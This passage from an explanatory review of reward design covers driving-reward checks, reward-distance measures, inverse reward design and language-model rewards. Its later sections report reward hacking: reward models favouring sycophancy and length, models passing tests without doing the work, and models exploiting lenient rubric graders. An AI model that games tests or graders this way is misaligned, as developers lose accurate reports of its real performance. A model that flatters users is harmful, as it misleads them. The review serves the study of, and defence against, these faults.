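Knox and colleagues also compared the ten rewards with their own list of eight important attributes: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. They judged that every reward lacked at least one of these, so the comparison is of little help in choosing between the rewards. They also call it highly subjective.

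All eight teams that described how they designed their reward used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. This may explain how a reward that favors crashing could go unnoticed. If designers only watch the agent, and it drives acceptably, they have no reason to calculate what a crash would earn.

### Loopholes in a trained agent's behaviour

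Designers use the loophole check when an agent has already learned to do something undesirable and they want to know whether the reward caused it. They take a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compare the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If the repaired trajectory has the higher return, the agent may not have found it yet, and the designers should examine the learning process instead.

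OpenAI had effectively made this comparison for CoastRunners, where the boat in the repaired trajectory leaves the lagoon and finishes the course.

The same calculation can find a loophole before an agent does. CIRL's reward, for example, includes nothing for reaching the destination, and arriving ends the run. On a 1 km route, the time limit is six minutes. A car that drove around at 60 km/h for all six minutes could earn up to 216,000, six times the 36,000 it would have earned by stopping at its destination the first time it got there. Knox and colleagues report no car that did this, and the system's penalties for wrong steering might have reduced what such a car could earn. Still, a reward for city driving should not give a car more for driving around than for arriving.

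It matters that the repair is small. If the designers compared the circling car with one that also drove faster and stayed closer to the middle of its lane, they wouldn't know which difference had changed the return.

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had removed such loopholes by trial and error, since a designer who sees a car going in circles will change the reward. Milder loopholes are harder to notice. In the racing game, Jaritz and colleagues penalised distance from the centre of the track, and reported that their cars failed to find the best line partly because the cars always steered towards the centre. A designer who didn't know much about racing might have mistaken this neat driving for success.

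### Whether a heavy penalty would keep the car parked

One practical objection to demanding human-level safety is that it would keep an untrained car from practicing. Such a car crashes a lot. If it crashes on half its trips and the penalty for a crash is 1,000,000, its expected return from driving is about −500,000, while its return from staying parked is 0. Staying parked is therefore the better choice at its current skill, so the car will learn not to drive. On this view, training requires a lenient penalty.

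Even a crash penalty well below a million can make staying parked score higher than driving. If success earns 10, a car that crashes half the time gets a higher average reward by staying parked once the penalty exceeds 10. That threshold rises to 90 for a car that succeeds nine times out of ten, and to 990 for one that succeeds 99 times out of 100.

Knox and colleagues reply that these changing limits are a reason not to build leniency into the reward. A penalty that suits a beginner is far too small for a good driver, so the penalty would have to keep rising as the car improved. But the reward is supposed to define the task, which doesn't change as the car gets better at driving.

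They suggest giving the true reward the risk tolerance that people want on real roads and dealing with the learning problem separately. The designers could start training with a policy that already drives fairly well, or add temporary shaping that reduces the collision penalty at first and gradually restores it to full value. Once the shaping ends, the reward ranks policies as the designers intended.

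The argument about what the reward should define is convincing. A car that crashes on half its trips should stay parked, and crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so designers can be lenient there for a while. But Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way to see whether the method works in practice, and they list a demonstration as a task for future research.

### Later use of the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues looked for comprehensive ways to validate driving rewards and found only these eight checks. They object that people have to do the checks by hand, and that nobody can manually verify whether a reward encourages unintended behaviour in a setting as complex as driving. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to rule out loopholes, but it is less persuasive against the ordering and indifference checks, which need only three returns and could have exposed the worst rewards in the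 survey within an hour. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automatic checks.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes another way to automate part of the work, using a model checker. This program searches the possible runs of a simplified system for one that breaks a stated rule. The rules here concern the reward, for example, that it must fall when the car gets too close to an obstacle. If the program finds a violation, it returns the run as a counterexample, and the designers can correct the reward before training. The search can be far more thorough than a person's check of three trajectories, but it covers only the rules somebody has written.

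Recent driving rewards still contain many of the terms the survey criticised. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for braking less and for each moment without a collision, both of which a parked car would also earn. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote 200 rewards for a racing game, and one of the most common components rewarded staying near the centre of the track. The same term had kept Jaritz and colleagues' cars from taking the best line.

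The indifference check also raises questions about a newer reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives 1 for reaching the goal. The penalty for a collision is a random amount between 0 and 3, plus a tenth of the car's speed. If a collision ends the run, the car is going at 10 metres per second, and the small terms for things like comfort are ignored, the penalty is between 1 and 4. Even at the largest penalty, four successes would offset one crash. The weights vary on purpose during training, so they may not represent anyone's view of acceptable risk. But anyone using one of these settings on a road would have to choose a much larger penalty.

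Outside driving, researchers have mostly used the ordering check. Muslimani and colleagues turned it from a yes-or-no test into the agreement score that they tried out with practitioners. Shi and Knox cite the survey's findings on redundant terms and mismatched preferences as reasons for their own design procedure, which is meant to prevent such faults. Knox and colleagues proposed applying the whole set of checks to many kinds of task, but nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of another field. Knox and colleagues' belief that the same flaws are common elsewhere therefore rests mainly on conversations with other researchers.

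### Outcomes nobody wrote down

A reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −1,000,000 for a crash passes both central checks. It also gives a successful trip the same 10 whether or not the car blocks an ambulance on the way. The ordering check would reveal this immediately, but only if someone thought to compare a trip that blocks an ambulance with one that doesn't. The indifference check has the same limitation, because it uses only the outcomes someone has included.

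The check for missing attributes is meant to help here, but it compares the reward with a list, and the people who write the list may well forget the same things the designers forgot. Knox and colleagues' list includes effects on the world outside the car, which covers the ambulance in principle but is too broad to specify what to measure. Knox and colleagues also say that a learning system can't measure some of the outcomes people value, so designers may know that an attribute is missing and still be unable to add it.

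A calculation on paper can also give the wrong total if the car fails to register a crash or the code doesn't match the formula. A collision penalty of −1,000,000 has no effect if the sensor misses a collision with a cyclist, and a flipped sign in the code would turn the penalty into a bonus. Designers can catch the flipped sign by running their example trajectories through the reward code and comparing the output with the totals they worked out by hand. To catch the faulty sensor, they need a record of real collisions that doesn't depend on it.

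## Comparing a draft reward with human preferences and untried situations

The ordering check shows whether a reward ranks a given pair of outcomes the same way a person does. Two draft rewards can both fail it and differ greatly in quality, so designers also need to know how closely each draft matches human preferences. Separately, some methods search for situations that nobody thought to include.

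### Scoring agreement with a ranking

Muslimani and colleagues call their agreement score the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To compute it, somebody first ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst. The ranking can also include gambles, such as a 90 percent chance of a successful trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash. The designer then works out each trajectory's return, using the reward function and its discount factor, and compares the two rankings pair by pair:

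σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b, which equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

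For example, a passenger might say that trips 1 and 2 are both better than trip 3, without comparing 1 with 2. The reward gives trip 3 a lower return than trip 1 but a higher return than trip 2. Its ranking matches the passenger's for one pair and reverses it for the other, and there are no ties, so the score is (1 − 1)/√(2 × 2) = 0.

Muslimani and colleagues also score Knox's example of a driving reward on four outcomes: a successful trip, a parked car, a crash and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The reward ranks the gamble above the parked car, while most people would rank it below. The reward and people agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. That may look respectable, even though optimizing this reward would put a car on the road that crashes on one trip in ten. The score counts all pairs equally, however much people care about them. Adding a fifth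 outcome that both people and the reward rank last, such as an even worse crash, would raise the score to 0.8 without any change to the reward.

The choice of trajectories therefore matters a lot. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, and they got theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. This is encouraging because 12 trajectories are much easier for people to rank, but Hungry Thirsty is a small grid with four reward values. A city street has far more kinds of behaviour, so 12 may not be enough there.

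They also prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the score, and neither does potential-based shaping if both members of each pair have the same starting conditions. The proof is for runs that never end, where shaping only subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return, which cancels out when two trips start in the same place. If one trip starts in the city centre and the other in a suburb, shaping can reverse their ranking.

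### What the study of practitioners tested

The 11 practitioners chose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards under three conditions. They saw the rewards alone, the rewards with their alignment scores, or the rewards with the scores and a chart comparing the rankings. Afterwards they rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

| Information | Correct choices | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
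| Rewards and scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, scores and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants took about half as long with the score as without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to produce the ranking.

The study had only 11 participants, and three of them chose perfectly without help, so the score may matter less to the most skilled designers. A more important limit is that the study had no real domain expert. The researchers generated the expert's ranking from the task metric and used the same metric to decide which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that people can make good use of an accurate ranking, but it doesn't test how accurate a real expert's ranking would be. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a ranking that misrepresents someone's views could mislead the designer.

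Even in the Lunar Lander study, which used an expert's preferences, one reward that a participant tuned using the score failed completely. The score can only reflect the ranked trajectories, and training may lead an agent to very different ones.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a trusted reward function already exists, designers can compare a draft with it and don't need a ranking. They usually train an agent on the draft and score its behaviour with the trusted reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead, because training may fail even though the draft is good, and the agent may behave well even though the draft is bad. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the draft ranks A first and C above B. The agent will still go to A, and the fault will appear only when A becomes unavailable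 and the agent goes to C.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" proposes a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which can be computed without training a policy. EPIC removes the effects of potential-based shaping and scale before it compares two rewards, because subtracting one reward's numbers from the other's would be misleading. Multiplying a reward by a hundred gives very different numbers but leads to the same behaviour, and shaping can change every number without changing which policy is best. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 have almost the same numbers but favour opposite behaviour.

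The first step replaces each reward R with a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, as before. The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E means the average over those draws. To see why this removes shaping, put the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into the formula and write m for the average potential:

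γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = 0

Everything cancels, so a reward has the same standard form with or without shaping. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so this step removes differences of scale.

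A guard robot should spend its time at a gate instead of in the yard. Reward 1 gives 1 for each step that ends at the gate, and reward 2 gives 1 for each step that begins there. Their totals hardly differ over a long run. The table lists the four possible steps, assuming no discounting and that both places are equally likely in the random draws.

| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Standard form of either |
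|---|---|---|---|
| Yard to yard | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Yard to gate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gate to yard | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gate to gate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The original numbers have a correlation of zero, so the rewards would seem unrelated if compared directly. For the step from yard to gate, reward 2 gives 0. The formula adds 1 (the average for steps out of the gate), subtracts 0 (the average for steps out of the yard) and subtracts 0.5 (the overall average), which leaves 0.5. Both rewards have the same standard form, so their EPIC distance is 0.

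Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that learns from the wrong reward loses a return of at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance between the two rewards, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the trusted reward, γ is the discount factor, and K is larger if the trained agents take steps that are rare in the sample. This guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, rewards of typical size 1 and K at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.05 guarantees only that the loss is at most 80, when an agent that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 100.

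The distance also depends on which steps are in the sample. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. On steps from an agent moving at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, while that of a reward learned from labelled examples was 0.036, so Mirage looked better. But agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for agents trained on the learned reward. Steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour included the spot more often, and on those steps Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

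### Later distances and the missing reference

EPIC's random draws combine states that could never follow each other, such as a home robot in the kitchen and the same robot in the bedroom a moment later. A reward model may give arbitrary outputs for such steps because they are unlike its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves.

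In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. Agents trained on one learned reward had an average true return of 82, and agents trained on another had 33. EPIC rated the worse reward as slightly closer to the true reward, with a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one. However, DARD needs a good model of the environment, and it can be sensitive to noise when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward.

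In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) describe a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Besides differences in shaping and scale, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) ignores differences that average out over a step's random outcomes. For example, it treats a step that always gives a reward of 1 like one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on which state the agent reaches. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the largest possible loss, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means that some policies would cause a large one.

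Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates were less reliable in the simulated robot arm, where the possible positions are continuous. The distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The two pairs were ranked correctly, but an estimate of 0.90 would not have shown that the rewards in the first pair were equivalent. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related difficulty that computing EPIC exactly requires the reward for every possible step. This is feasible only in small environments, so comparisons in larger ones have to rely on a sample that may be sparse.

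All of these distances compare the draft with a second reward function, and a designer who had a correct one would have little need for the draft. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards produced by different methods, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This seems risky when designers share blind spots. All ten driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail lacked something important, and they would still have lacked it if they had agreed with each other.

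The distances have a narrower use in design. Booth and colleagues recommend that a team keep one fixed reward that defines the task and another that it tunes for the learner. A distance can show whether the tuned reward still specifies the same task.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the proposal by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to treat a written reward as evidence about the goal, assumes that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Bayes' rule turns this evidence into probabilities:

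P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

Here w̃ stands for the weights that the designer wrote, w for weights that might express the real goal, and M for the environment that the designer had in mind. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The probability of writing w̃ when the goal is w depends on how good the resulting behaviour would be:

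P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average value, according to w, of what a robot trained on w̃ would do in M. β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. If β = 0, all written rewards are equally likely, so we learn nothing about w from the one chosen. The designer almost always picks one of the best rewards when β is high.

The main example is a robot that has to reach a target in a landscape of grass and dirt. The designer wants it to stay off the grass where possible, and writes a reward that sends it around a lawn. Suppose for simplicity that the only alternative was a reward that would send it across. If the designer cares about the grass, going around is better by 2. If not, crossing is better by 1 because it is shorter. With β = 1, a designer who cares would write the first reward with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and one who doesn't would write it with probability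 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If the designer was equally likely to care or not at first, seeing this reward raises the probability that the designer cares to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77 percent.

The designer never thought about lava, and the landscape they had in mind contains none. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the designer was equally likely to write this reward whether lava is harmless or deadly. The calculation therefore doesn't change the probability that lava is deadly, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

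This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans with it in the right way. In the next table, the robot gets 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step. It can take a 4-step route that crosses a square of lava or an 8-step route that avoids it.

| Possible weight on lava | Return through lava | Return around it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
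| Worst case | −4 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average return crosses the lava, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a set of plausible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case return across them. In this example, the robot takes the detour.

They tested this on simulated maps with 5 percent lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no label for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The method did worse when a program first classified every square as grass, dirt or target, because it then had to use a weighted sum of the original numbers to explain behaviour planned from those labels. The method also helped in a test with two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed about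 new terrain. The robot headed for the target on which both agreed.

The table also shows a drawback of this caution, since the robot would avoid the unfamiliar square even if it held a pot of gold worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list other limits: the method works only with weighted sums, has to solve many planning problems, and models the designer's mistakes as random. The last assumption fits poorly with the Hungry Thirsty study, in which most experts made the same kind of mistake. A few of the experts' rewards failed even in the easiest layouts, where inverse reward design would have treated them as good evidence.

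A designer can improve the evidence by writing a separate reward for each environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) infer one reward that fits them all. They found this faster and easier than writing a single reward for all the environments at once, and it gave better results. It worked best when the separate problems were simpler than the whole.

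### Choosing which situations to show the designer

A robot could ask about lava instead of always avoiding it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses inverse reward design to find useful questions for the designer. The designer writes a reward that works in a few environments, and a program samples reward weightings that could plausibly express the same goal. The program then searches many other environments for the one where the designer's next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the weights. This is usually an environment where the plausible weightings lead to different behaviour. Another map of grass and dirt would provide little information, but a map with lava would separate the weightings that penalise lava from those that don't. The designer revises the reward after seeing the new environment, and the process repeats.

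He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, their method recovered a better reward than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. No true reward was available this time, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the researchers' method led to the fewest violations in environments the experts had not seen.

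Choosing the environments by counting violations finds only the faults somebody has written a rule for, though He and Dragan say that companies commonly do this. In several of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In some of these, it only just avoided a collision. The rules also allowed tailgating.

The method can choose only from the environments it has. If the simulator contains no ambulances, the program will never present a case with one, and the designer has to think of that case unaided. The method also assumes that some setting of the weights is right everywhere, although designers can add a new quantity when they notice that one is missing. It is slow because the program has to plan a route for every plausible set of weights in every candidate environment. Finally, He and Dragan cannot guarantee that it will find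 the cases where a reward fails.

### Asking which outcomes the user expected

People may also write a bad reward because they are wrong about the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give the example of a user who wants a robot to press the safe one of two switches but has mixed up which is which. Any reward that looks right to this user will make the robot press the unsafe switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that methods such as inverse reward design can fail here, because no single reward is right both in the world the user imagines and in the real one.

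The example depends on a set-up in which the reward goes to actions and the robot takes no action after the outcome, so the user can reward only the pressing of a switch. A reward for reaching the safe outcome would work no matter how confused the user was about the switches. This is another reason to follow the textbook advice of rewarding results instead of methods, but people can't always measure the result.

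Mechergui and Sreedharan define a reward as misspecified if some policy that is optimal under it fails to meet the user's expectations. An expectation is a statement about how often the robot should visit certain states, such as "never" for a wet floor. Their method requires a model of what the user believes about the world. A program works out which policies would be best if those beliefs were true, then lists the states that all of these policies visit, which might be goals, and the states that none of them visits, which might be forbidden. It then looks for a policy in the real world that visits every state on the first list and none on the second. If there isn't one, it asks the user whether the robot must visit or avoid the states that cause the conflict.

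The researchers tested the new method on small grids with obstacles, puddles and similar features. It needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, with the highest figure for a grid of 121 squares. It is guaranteed to violate none of the user's expectations if its model of the user's beliefs is correct and the user answers every question correctly. In the tests, a program with access to the right answers played the user. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but the comparison favours the new method, because the rival could not ask questions and the researchers had replaced its Bayesian calculation with a shortcut.

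### When the model of the person is wrong

All the methods that learn from people depend on people's answers, and methods that infer a goal from those answers also need a model of how people choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study one way such a model can be wrong. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

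The usual model gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × value). With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model that EARS uses for comparisons. The probabilities must add up to 1 over all the options, so the same choice can mean different things depending on what else was available. If the shopper noticed only one packet, they would have chosen it with probability 1 whatever their tastes, so we can't learn anything about their tastes from the purchase.

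Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot a route across a grid with lava. The robot had a wrong list of the routes they could have shown. The table gives the average loss in true return compared with having the right list. The best route here means the best one on either list.

| Could the person show the best route? | Robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
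| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | 0.00 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so a wrong list often did no harm. The average in the last row is high because a few cases had very large losses, up to 24.7. In the worst cases, the person could show only bad routes and picked the least bad. The robot's list contained better routes but none that were worse, so to the robot, the person seemed to have deliberately chosen the worst one. It concluded that they wanted a long trip through a lot of lava.

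The mistake can also arise because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. In another test, the simulated person therefore considered only routes that ended at the square labelled "goal". The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot treated this route as one the person had rejected, and so learned a badly wrong reward.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt, since this makes the worst case less likely. Their experiments were simulations on small grids, mostly with lists drawn at random, so they don't show how often real people would cause such errors. The problem applies to written rewards, because inverse reward design needs a list of the rewards the designer could have written. If the list includes rewards that penalize noise in residential streets, but the designer never thought of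 noise, the program may infer from the missing penalty that noise doesn't matter.

Ranking trajectories is safer in this respect, because the designer knows exactly which ones the person saw. The person may still overlook something in them, such as a dangerous force that doesn't show on video. A robot that has to guess which options the person had can detect an error if the person chooses something that isn't on its list. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on safe behaviour. But the shopper's expensive peanuts were on the robot's list, so the purchase would not have revealed the mistake.

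## Rewards built from ratings, learned models and automatic graders

Developers of language models score an answer by fitting a model to people's ratings, running tests on the answer, or having another language model grade it against written criteria. They can't weight a few measurements, as they might for a car, because nobody has a formula for a good answer to a medical question. With all three methods, the model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A response is a complete trajectory, and it usually gets a single score at the end.

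### Reward models fitted to ratings

A rater typically reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It is usually a language model that they have altered to output one number instead of text. The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as one version of EARS did:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two responses. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of −ln P as small as possible, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being picked. The error, −ln P, is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together. Only the difference between the scores affects P, so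 a score means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Once trained, the reward model can score millions of responses that no person has read. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model being trained moves too far from the original language model, because training may otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes.

A weak preference among raters can become a strong one in the trained model. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. A reward model that best fits these ratings scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training maximizes the score, so unless the penalty prevents it, the model will learn to write long answers nearly all the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which training greatly amplified a slight skew towards long answers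 in the data.

The scores also depend on who the raters are. A doctor might reject a friendly medical answer because of a wrong dose that most people would miss. If half the raters want a brief answer and half want a detailed one, both answers get the same score, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Developers decide how much of the model's work to show the raters and what to tell them, such as whether accuracy matters more than politeness.

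People judge answers partly by preferences that their instructions don't mention. According to research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, one of the best predictors of whether people prefer an answer is whether it matches the user's beliefs. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to favour sycophancy, which is flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth.

Reward models' preferences can also differ from those of the people they are meant to represent. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and compared models' preferences with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of all evaluations, and in more than half of the evaluations concerning jargon or vagueness.

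Later reward models still have such biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. They reduced some of the simpler biases with a small amount of labelled data. But *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards others. For example, if long answers no longer score well, overconfident ones may still score well.

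### Tests as rewards

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with test cases for programming problems and automatic checks for mathematics. One version, trained only on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. The rewards did not measure readability, and DeepSeek added further training stages to improve it.

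Larger software tasks often come from real projects. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes collecting reported problems together with the changes that solved them. The model has to pass the tests that failed before the original change and passed after it, without breaking the tests that passed both times. The developers built more than 10,000 such tasks in nine programming languages. Programmers wrote the tests to maintain their own projects, but those tests determine much of what this reward measures. If a model's repair breaks a feature that no test covers, the reward doesn't change.

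Even a very simple check can be too loose. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. The right format was one marked block for the reasoning and one for the answer. The training check required only that both kinds of block be present, but the evaluation allowed exactly one of each. With a standard training method, the model began to split its reasoning into several blocks.

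| Training steps | Answers with format errors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125% |
| 2,000 | 2.75% |
| 2,500 | 6.875% |
| 3,000 | 46.625% |

These percentages are consistent with eight answers to each of the 100 test questions, in which case the errors would have risen from 1 to 373 of the 800 answers. The format reward neither favoured nor penalised extra blocks, yet they spread to nearly half the answers. The arithmetic in the published examples is correct, so a reader might notice only clumsy formatting.

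The researchers discovered the fault because they evaluated the model with a stricter rule than they had used in training. The training check would not have revealed it. They present their own training method as more resistant to this kind of fault. In an experiment, they added extra blocks to successful answers for ten steps. The error rate then rose to 0.875 percent with the standard method and stayed at zero with theirs. Counting the blocks during training would have been a simpler fix.

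Tests for more complicated tasks leave more room for error. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks in which a model types commands on a computer. They told several models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task as intended, and confirmed that this was possible for 331 of the tasks, or 18 percent. The most common type of exploit, used in 2,243 of the 3,632 successful attempts, was a solution that passed the tests but did no meaningful work. The researchers had asked the models to cheat, so these numbers don't show how often models would cheat in ordinary training. But developers use the same kind of tests as rewards, and training can reinforce an exploit that a model finds by accident.

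Bercovich and colleagues say that people who create such tasks are under pressure to deliver them quickly, often without thoroughly trying to break the tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this step by having language models attack the tests and repair the weaknesses they find. In one benchmark, the success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62 percent to zero. In another, it fell only from 50 to 39 percent across 77 tasks.

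The software that runs a test can also have bugs. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to create slides and interactive web pages, reports that an early evaluation program sent the model a standard template instead of the user's topic. This made the gains from training look larger than they were. The researchers now check that 500 prompts produce 500 different titles, which is an easy way to notice if a model has stopped receiving the topic.

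### Language models that apply written criteria

For tasks that a program can't check, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), recent technical reports suggest that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use some form of this method, though they document it only partly.

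Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something a response should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward like this, ignoring minus signs when they add up the weights:

R = (weights of good things included + weights of bad things avoided)/(sum of all weights)

Suppose a response to a question about headaches is graded on whether it includes advice on when to see a doctor (weight 5), the usual dose of a painkiller (3) and a false claim (−2). A response that includes all three gets (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. An accurate response that leaves out the dose gets 5 points for the advice and 2 for avoiding the false claim, so it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The response with the false claim therefore gets the higher reward, even if the grader makes no mistakes.

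Somebody has to choose the criteria, the weights and the grader. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a widely used set of medical conversations, but language models now write many such lists. Developers can set the weights themselves or fit them to rankings of responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted the weights to rankings, starting from a list of 329 items. The model being trained both scored the items and ranked the responses, following a written set of principles, so people influenced the weights mainly through those principles.

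Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish errors by the grader from gaps in the criteria. To study grader errors, they trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading language models then graded the responses again using the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three leading models rejected.

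| Subject | Weak grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the leading models on 83 percent of the medical criteria, but as training went on, the model being trained increasingly produced responses that GPT-4o-mini graded too generously. Most of the grading errors were simple. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when a response met only one of two requirements, implied something without stating it, or was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. The stronger grader made the same kinds of errors about a seventh as often.

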